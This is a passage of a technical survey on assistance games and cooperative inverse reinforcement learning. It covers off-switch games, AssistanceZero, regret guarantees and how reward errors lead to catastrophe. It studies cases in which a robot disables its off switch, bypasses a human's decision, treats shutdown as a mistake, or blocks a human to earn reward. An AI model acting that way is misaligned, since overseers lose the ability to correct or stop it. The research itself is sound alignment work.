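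The human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is therefore not always to give one. The average gain here is small. The expected total over all values of $\theta$ rises from 69 to about 69.27, because the lesson changes the outcome only when the human likes the two products almost equally. The problem for designers is more general, because a human who understands the robot has a reason to break the assumption that standard IRL relies on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward.

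Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a game in which the same assumption does more damage. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the human wants. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B. A human working alone towards B would have no preference between these two places and would choose each half the time. A block at the side is therefore only twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot's probability for A was $b$, seeing a block at the side raises it to

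$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 0.2, the new probability is one third, and the robot builds B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a human who wants A has no move that will stop the robot from building B, even if the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational. This limit disappears if the robot assumes the human chooses moves to inform it. A human who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side means the human wants A.

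### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, the human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and chose its own moves. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a point on the grid. The robot knew where the points were but had to infer the weights, which could be positive or negative.

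The robot used a standard form of IRL that tries to match the total of each feature along the path it has seen. Computing the human's exact best response was too expensive, so the researchers approximated it by choosing the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\theta^{\top}\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals along the path, and $\theta^{\top}\phi(\tau)$ is the path's reward. The list $\phi_\theta$ gives the average totals the robot would expect from someone whose weights are $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to make the path informative. In one example, the grid had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited both areas.

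They tested both kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly chosen sets of weights. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives the averages:

| Measure | 3 features, expert / instructive | 10 features, expert / instructive |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 / 0.2 | 16.1 / 4.3 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 / 1.0 | 15.3 / 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98 per cent with 3 features and by 73 per cent with 10. Chance does not plausibly explain the differences between conditions (F > 962 for every measure). With 10 features, the robot's inferred rewards were almost as far from the true ones as after an expert demonstration, yet its regret was much lower.

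A further experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects random movement learns nothing from a path. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human can't show it which set of weights is right, because many sets lead to the same optimal path. Allowing for some noise makes small differences between paths informative.

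A program played the human in all of these games, and it chose its paths based on how the robot would learn from them. The results therefore show how much a good teacher could help this kind of robot, but not whether people would teach it well.

### Good responses without a shared code

Even when each player responds perfectly to the other, the pair may miss the best outcome. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a game in which a robot must later choose whether to enter a region with lava, which some humans like and others dislike. The human first gives a demonstration in a place where lava makes no difference and several paths are equally good.

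If the human picks among these paths at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can improve on this alone, because a deliberate choice doesn't help if the robot ignores it, and a random choice gives the robot nothing to interpret. But the two could agree that one path means "I like lava" and another means "I don't". The human would lose nothing in the demonstration, and the robot would always choose correctly afterwards.

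The opposite code would work just as well. If the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot makes the wrong choice every time, even though each policy belongs to an optimal pair. So an optimal pair in a CIRL game achieves what two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at one.

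### Expected reward and actual regret

CIRL maximises reward only on average over the possible values of $\theta$, so a robot that plays well can still have regret, as in the sawdust example. The office-supply game shows how much regret it can have.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the robot's belief with a human in the office-supply game who makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that sees the human make one of each infers that $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Its mean estimate is 0.5, so it makes 50 of each. If $\theta$ is actually 0.4, these are worth 50, but 90 staples would have been worth $90 \times 0.6 = 54$, so the robot's regret is 4.

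A test of the robot's policy alone would count this as misalignment for any ε below 4. By the game's standard, the robot made no mistake, because it could not tell from what it had seen whether the human was at 0.4 or at 0.6, where 90 paperclips would have been best.

The robot's regret depends heavily on how the human plays. The next table compares three human policies, assuming the robot responds optimally to each. Regret is the difference in reward between the supplies the robot makes and the best supplies it could have made had it known $\theta$. The averages treat all values of $\theta$ as equally likely.

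| Human makes one of each when θ is | Average total reward | Robot's average regret | Robot's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Exactly 0.5 (expert) | 69.00 | 0.28 | Just under 5 |
| Between 41/92 and 51/92 (optimal) | 69.27 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

Even in the best pair, the robot has a little regret, so it is not exactly aligned by the definition of Brown and colleagues. When $\theta$ is just above 4/9, it makes 90 staples although 50 of each would be slightly better, because the human would lose more by giving a different signal than the robot would gain from it.

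The averages also depend on the prior. With thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, the average regret is only 1.11 because most values of $\theta$ lead to no regret. If nearly all of the robot's customers had a $\theta$ of about 0.35 and the robot still started with a uniform prior, its regret would be about 8.5 with nearly every one of them.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark between these two standards. Its *assistance regret* compares the reward that a human and an assistant earn over many rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Even in that best pair, the assistant has to learn the human's wishes from the human's actions, so a pair with no assistance regret may still earn less than one whose assistant knew the wishes from the start.

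### Whether the robot will allow a human to switch it off

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is considering one action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, $U$, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

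Suppose the workshop robot is about to clear away the sawdust. It believes the pile is rubbish with probability 0.8, which would make clearing it worth 10, and that the owner needs it with probability 0.2, which would make clearing it worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the robot waits, a rational owner lets it continue when the pile is rubbish and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$.

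In general, a rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The better of acting at once and switching itself off is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. It is strict whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot free information about whether the action is good, and such information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

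This reasoning assumes that the owner chooses well. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e$. The robot should still wait if the owner is wrong one time in ten, but it should act at once if the owner is wrong more than one time in three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

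They also derive a general formula for imperfect humans. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term is the gain from the human's tendency to allow good actions and stop bad ones, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

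A robot with no uncertainty has nothing to gain from waiting. If it is certain that clearing the pile is worth 10, it does better to act at once whenever there is any chance that the owner will stop it by mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a robot that first learns about the human's utility from a set of stated preferences. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, and a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred to the human. If asking carries a penalty, they show, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

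Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, however, that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about $U$ in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

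The result also changes if the robot knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

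| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, while a human with version 2.0 agrees, because it would be worth 2. The average over both cases is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The extra value comes from humans with version 1.0, who would have refused old code that worked on their computers. Under the best policy here, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. If the assistant could tell the human everything it had seen, it could always defer without loss.

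All these calculations assume that the robot has a sound model of what the human might want. Carey (2017) replied to the original result in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, arguing that the incentive to obey a shutdown command depends on a correctly specified prior and reward model. The robot learns about $\theta$ by putting different values into a formula for the reward. If a programmer has made a mistake in the formula, evidence about $\theta$ won't necessarily correct it. A wrong prior causes similar trouble. If the workshop robot assigns zero probability to its owner needing the sawdust, no evidence will raise that probability under Bayes' rule, and the robot will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

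Carey argues that an off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the prior and the reward model being free of errors. He would prefer a small, separate module that carries out shutdown commands and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The module would not be enough by itself, because a robot with the wrong reward model might still avoid situations in which the human could use the module. The robot must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even when other parts of the robot's design are wrong.

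## Can the cooperative game be solved in practice?

Building a robot from a CIRL game involves three difficulties. A computer has to find a good pair of policies in a reasonable time. The robot then has to work with a person who never agreed to follow the human policy in that pair. And a designer has to specify in advance which rewards the person might have and how likely each one is. Progress on one difficulty often doesn't help with the others.

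### Computing a good pair of policies

The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction must search every rule that assigns a human action to each possible $\theta$, which limited their method to tiny games.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the rules from the search. A plan for the robot already specifies what it will do after each thing the human might do. The human knows $\theta$, so for any given $\theta$ the computer can work out which human action turns out best under that plan and ignore the rest. Let $\sigma$ be a plan that starts with the robot action $a^{\text{robot}}$ and continues with the plan $v(a)$ if the human takes action $a$. Its value in the hidden state $s$, which includes $\theta$, is

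$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a^{\text{robot}})\,\alpha_{v(a)}(s')$$

The maximum over human actions replaces the search over rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the robot's policy is still optimal and that this change reduces the computation in each step by a factor of $|A_{\text{human}}|^{|\Theta|}$.

The new method was tested against the old one on a cooking game. On each turn, the human and the robot each prepare one ingredient or do nothing, and both get a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal the human wants. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the old method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

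These kitchen problems are still very small. Fisac, Gates and colleagues had already acknowledged in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) that a reduction of this kind doesn't make the problem tractable in general. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which means a fast algorithm for all of them would also give a fast way to solve every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and few computer scientists expect one.

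### Coordinating with someone who has agreed to nothing

An optimal pair of strategies earns its expected reward only if the human follows the one assigned to them. Fisac and colleagues therefore replaced the perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science. The model human chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the team's expected reward after that action and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. $Q$ takes into account how the action will change the robot's belief, so this human is *pedagogic* and tends to teach when teaching raises the expected reward. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning it interprets each action as the choice of someone who knows the robot is learning.

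In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. The human waits for one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that uses standard IRL doesn't work out what this means, and the meal fails. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup. The human acts the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret the wait differently.

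Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the team would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes:

| Human's reliability | Standard IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The method helps little when the human's choices are close to random. The figures also come from a simulated human who teaches exactly as the theory expects. Malik and colleagues tested some cases where the robot's model of the human did not match the simulated human. When the human taught, the team succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even if the human made mistakes. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, success fell to about 70 per cent with a rational human and 40 per cent with a noisy one. Much therefore depends on whether real people teach.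 Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs of teaching in a small pilot study, which they called very preliminary.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac asked how much of this reasoning a robot needs. Their block-building game showed a limit on what a robot can learn if it treats the human as someone working alone, and they prove a general version of it. Suppose a lone human has $k$ equally good moves under goal A and $m$ under goal B, and all the good moves for A are also good for B. If the robot's probability for A was $b$ and it sees one of these shared moves, then as the human becomes perfectly rational the new probability approaches

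$$\frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}$$

Even with a perfectly rational human, this is below 1 if the robot started with any doubt. In the block-building game, shape A has one good move (a block at the side) and shape B has two (at the side or on top), so $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2.

One round of reasoning about teaching removes the limit. The human imagines a slightly unreliable robot that learns in this naive way. A block at the side would leave that robot less sure of B and more likely to misplace its own block. Someone who wants B therefore has a reason to put the block on top, and only someone who wants A still puts it at the side. A robot that expects the human to think like this becomes certain of A when it sees a block at the side, however unlikely A seemed before.

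Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call *action-separable*. In these games, every goal has teaching moves that no other goal shares, and using them doesn't lower the team's reward. The computing time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The conditions are restrictive. Each goal needs its own move, so the human must have at least as many moves as there are goals. Teaching must also not reduce the reward, which rules out the game with paperclips and staples. If the imagined robot hardly ever errs and A seemed unlikely at the start, the human's two moves have almost the same expected value, so only an extremely rational person would choose reliably between them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation in the two-shape game, without human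 players.

### Acting before the lesson is over

Many systems that learn a reward first estimate it from demonstrations or answers to questions, and then optimise the estimate. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a machine can do better if it uses a single policy for both learning and acting.

One example is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and can't yet say which filling she wants. A two-stage robot has to wait for her answer before it starts. A robot that plays the assistance game can make the crust in the meantime, because every pie needs one, and leave the filling until later.

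The size of the advantage depends on the timing. Suppose the answer comes after three steps, the crust takes three steps, and the rest takes one. The two-stage robot finishes after seven steps, and the other robot finishes after four. If a finished pie is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the two-stage robot's pie is worth $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ and the other robot's is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

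The general argument is that two-stage learning is an assistance game in which all communication must come before any useful action. Removing this restriction can't reduce the best achievable reward. Without it, a robot can also save its questions for matters that affect what it will do next and keep learning from what the person does while they work.

The argument concerns the best possible policy, which a computer may be unable to find. Learning the reward first and then acting on it is usually easier than solving both problems together. Separate stages also give people a chance to examine the estimated reward before the machine acts on it, which they don't have when a robot learns and acts at the same time.

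### AssistanceZero

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with very few possible rewards, usually around ten. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, approximately solved one with about $10^{400}$. The game takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human wants to build a particular house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten types of block, including air. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one.

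Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. Fixing the human model turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone, as Shah and colleagues had shown, and means the assistant doesn't rely on any prior agreement with its user. But because the researchers optimised only the assistant's policy, they gave up the search for the best possible pair of human and assistant policies.

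Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the assistant didn't know the plan, it placed many wrong blocks early in training and learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from acting and taking the same actions itself.

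AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. This requires predicting what will happen after each move and how much reward it will bring. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the human's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location, as well as to choose moves and estimate their long-term value. The assistant uses these predictions to plan.

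In a first comparison, a simulated human working alone used 200 building actions. The best PPO assistant reduced this to 191 and built 7 per cent of the house, whereas AssistanceZero reduced it to 158 and built 27 per cent.

The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models with the recordings. After five minutes, the real people had completed 42 per cent of a house. Models trained purely to maximise reward had completed 96 or 97 per cent, and they predicted people's actions badly. The best model trained purely to imitate people predicted their actions well but had completed only 17 per cent. A combination of imitation and planning reached 44 per cent, and the researchers used it for the final assistant.

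They then compared that assistant with two others. One predicted what the human would do next and did it when confident, much as autocomplete does. They made the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here meant training the autocomplete assistant further to imitate an expert human helper. The results below come from houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training, with a simulated human:

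| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the SFT assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

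This is good evidence that an assistance game can be worth solving even approximately, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual ways of training AI assistants. The SFT assistant had only a handful of recorded sessions of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. They thought people would struggle to judge single moves in Minecraft, such as a step to the left.

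### Where the prior comes from

The Minecraft game used a dataset of houses as the prior, but designers have no similar dataset of everything a person might want. Rohin Shah, despite his work on the advantages of assistance, gives this as a reason for not working on such algorithms. These algorithms need explicit probability distributions over very large spaces of rewards, and he thinks general AI will probably arrive before anyone has good techniques for handling them.

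He has another objection to relying on assistance games if general AI comes from deep learning. Training selects a program that does well on the training data, and nobody designs how that program reasons. Among programs that fit the data equally well, some might stay uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them while others might not, and training on behaviour alone would not distinguish them.

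AssistanceZero is a partial answer to the point about large distributions. Its network gives probabilities for ten types of block at each of 1,100 locations, which takes 11,000 numbers rather than a list of $10^{400}$ houses. These probabilities are enough because the reward adds up block by block, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that location. The network also learned them from simulated games in which it was trained on the correct plan. Size alone is therefore not a barrier when the reward has a simple, known structure and somebody can supply correct answers. Human wishes in general meet neither condition, so Shah's objection still holds for the cases he has in mind.

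Some researchers avoid the prior. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) note in *AvE* that a person's goal is difficult to infer when there are many candidates or when the candidates are hard to identify. They propose that the machine should instead increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control their surroundings. A robot can do this without a list of goals, but empowerment is only a proxy for what the person wants, and people don't always want more control.

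Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, keep the human's objective as the standard but don't try to infer it. Their helper sees only the other agent's actions. It never sees the cost that both want to minimise, or how that cost changes with its own behaviour. They prove that repeated interaction still leads to optimal policies, provided the cost function $f$ meets two conditions. One is that its slope doesn't change too abruptly. The other is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which in its standard form requires, for some positive number $\mu$,

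$$\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,\bigl(f(x) - f^{\star}\bigr)$$

where $f^{\star}$ is the lowest possible cost. The slope can then be zero only where the cost is at its minimum, so the two agents can't get stuck in a false valley. Isa and colleagues report consistent convergence in experiments with people and with a reinforcement learning agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart.

The result shows that a machine can learn to act well for somebody without knowing what they want. It relies on an assumption about the shape of the objective instead of a prior, and this assumption suits smooth adjustments better than a choice between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. The machine also finishes without an estimate of the objective that it could carry over to a new task. Being able to reuse such an estimate was one of the main reasons for inferring rewards.

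### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues do not prove a bound on how far AssistanceZero falls short of the best possible pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a bound for a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the human sees a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees this reward and can learn from it.

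In its general form, their assistance regret uses only a share $\alpha$ of the best fixed pair's reward as the benchmark:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_{\text{human}},\,\pi_{\text{assistant}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_{\text{assistant}};\theta^{(t)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that the players receive in round $t$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the regret per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. If the players share a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the regret per round to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds without the code and 10,000 with it.

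The method treats the assistant's policy as a menu that lists a response to each human action, and the human picks the entry that suits their current preference. A new entry adds less value to a long menu than to a short one, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this property. The human's algorithm rarely changes its target menu, so the assistant has time to learn the responses by trial and error.

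The guarantee handles coordination by having the human follow a given algorithm. The assistant can use any learning method that tracks a changing target well enough, but the proof does not cover a human who behaves differently.

An example shows why the share is limited to 63 per cent. Suppose a workshop owner has six possible jobs but only two hand signals, and the robot must choose one of three tool trays to fetch for each signal. Tray A suits jobs 1 to 3, tray B suits jobs 4 to 6, and tray C suits jobs 2 to 5. If the robot starts with the most versatile tray, C, and then adds whichever tray covers the most remaining jobs, it covers five jobs. Trays A and B would have covered all six.

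With $k$ signals, each step of this method closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best coverage, which is never more than $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, so the method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to show that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent in every assistance game unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

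A guarantee of 63 per cent is a weak basis for calling a system aligned. If the best pair would earn 1 in every round, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.37 in every round. It also applies only to the total reward. If 30 per cent of the rounds involve one particular wish, an assistant that always fails on that wish and succeeds on every other earns an average of 0.7 per round. This is above the guaranteed 0.63, although anyone with that wish gets nothing. Such a policy is about as bad as a policy can be by the standard of Brown and colleagues, which requires low regret from every state.

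The figure also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the worst outcome is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and having no assistant is worth 0.7, then 63 per cent of the best is worse than having no assistant. The bound covers even the hardest games, so the algorithms may do better on others. In an action-separable game, for example, the method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac finds an optimal pair quickly. But a claim that a particular assistant will achieve more than 63 per cent needs evidence about that assistant's game.

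The preferences in this model can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can't avoid large losses if an opponent chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In one such game, the human has two signals for three possible wishes, and the players score 1 whenever the assistant identifies the wish. The best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would succeed in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the human and the assistant choose their policies independently, so in every round they have at most an even chance of communicating at least one of the wishes. The opponent can always pick that wish, so over $T$ rounds the players score at least $T/6$ less than the best pair would. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to an assistant whose behaviour influences what its user wants next.

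## Does a nearly correct reward function produce a nearly aligned agent?

A machine that learns a reward function from people ends up with an estimate, and estimates contain errors. If the error is small enough in every state, the agent's regret is small too. Brown and colleagues prove this for a robot that acts optimally for its own reward function $R'$ when the human's is $R$. The robot is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and discount factor if

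$$|R(s) - R'(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The two functions differ by at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ at each time step. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted differences sum to at most $\epsilon/2$. Replacing $R$ with $R'$ therefore changes the value of any policy by at most $\epsilon/2$.
2. The human's best policy is worth at least $V_R^{\star}(s) - \epsilon/2$ under $R'$. The robot's policy is optimal under $R'$, so it is worth at least as much there.
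3. Going back to $R$ lowers the value of the robot's policy by at most another $\epsilon/2$. Under the human's reward it is therefore worth at least $V_R^{\star}(s) - \epsilon$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, every state's reward must be right to within 0.005. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 100, so limiting regret to 1 per cent of that loss requires getting each reward right to within half a per cent of the reward scale. That accuracy may be achievable for a single state, but it is hard to achieve in all of them.

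The actual loss can nearly reach the bound. Suppose a robot must choose between two rooms and stay in the one it picks, and the human's rewards are 0.505 for one room and 0.495 for the other. A robot that assigns 0.5 to both may pick the worse room and lose 0.01 at every later step, or 0.99 in total.

A robot can also fail the condition and still be aligned, like the delivery robot that undervalued flowers in the first garden. Since the scale of a reward function doesn't affect its optimal policies, Brown and colleagues rescale both functions to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. They use the bound in a test that needs only two environments.

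### Rewards that are right on average

In a large environment nobody can check every state, so developers usually measure a learned reward's average error on a sample of data. A low average error allows much larger losses than an equally low error in every state. Suppose a workshop has 1,000 places where a robot can stand. The true reward is 0.9 everywhere except in a store cupboard, where it is 0. The learned reward is correct everywhere except in the cupboard, where it is 1, so its average error is only 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that starts next to the cupboard and follows the learned reward goes in and stays there. Its regret is 89.1, out of the 90 in discounted true reward that it could have earned by staying out.

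The average error is measured on the states in the data, but the robot's actions determine which states it visits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift, in which a reward model can predict well on its training data and badly on the data that the optimised policy produces. If the average error on the data is $\delta$, and the policy visits no state more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the data, the average error along the policy's path is at most $K\delta$, where $K$ is close to 1,000 in the workshop.

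Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how rare errors must be to rule out the worst outcome. In their simplest model, the human and the agent each give every state of the world a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the two values differ in at most a certain share of states. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if the expected value to the human always falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

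Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting of the switches | Value to the human | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings and still causes a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if the human considers no state perfect, some set of values that is wrong about only one state is catastrophic. With 20 switches, that is one error in 1,048,576 settings, so a limit on the error rate rules out catastrophe only if it allows no errors.

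The result is less severe if the human gives some perfect states the top value of 1. An agent that agrees with the human about even one of these has no reason to prefer a bad state to it. A catastrophic agent must therefore be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. If 100,000 of the settings were perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about nearly 10 per cent of all settings.

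These theorems show that a catastrophic agent could pass the training check, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. They also assume that a powerful enough agent can bring about any state it likes.

### Optimising less

A wrong value for one state in a million does harm because the agent searches for that state. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the *quantiliser* that Taylor proposed in 2016, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. If a quantiliser chose from the best 1 per cent of the settings for 20 switches, and its only error was ranking a crash first, it would cause the crash about once in 10,000 choices. The drawback is that it would usually choose a good setting rather than the best one.

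The amount of optimisation also matters when a system generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that its learned reward scores highest. The chosen answer scores at least as high on the learned reward as a single random answer with probability $n/(n+1)$. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts this probability with the regret, which can grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ when the average error of the reward model stays the same. Going from 4 answers to 100 raises the probability from 80 to 99 per cent but can make the regret five times as large.

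*Regularisation* limits optimisation by penalising an agent for moving away from a base policy, such as the behaviour it had before training on the reward. With a common form of penalty, the best policy chooses an outcome $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta R'(x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. A small $\beta$ keeps the agent close to the base policy, and a large one lets it pursue the reward harder. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that

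$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}(R - R')$$

The variance is that of the reward error on the data. $C$ measures coverage and is the largest factor by which the best policy for $R$, for $R'$ or for any mixture of the two makes an outcome more likely than it is in the data.

Suppose the data come from the base policy and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that $C$ is at most $e^{\beta}$. Let the variance be 0.0001, a typical error of 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, the regret is at most about 0.00014. With $\beta = 10$, the bound is about 11, which is uninformative because no outcome is worth more than 1. The same average accuracy therefore gives a strong guarantee only when optimisation is light.

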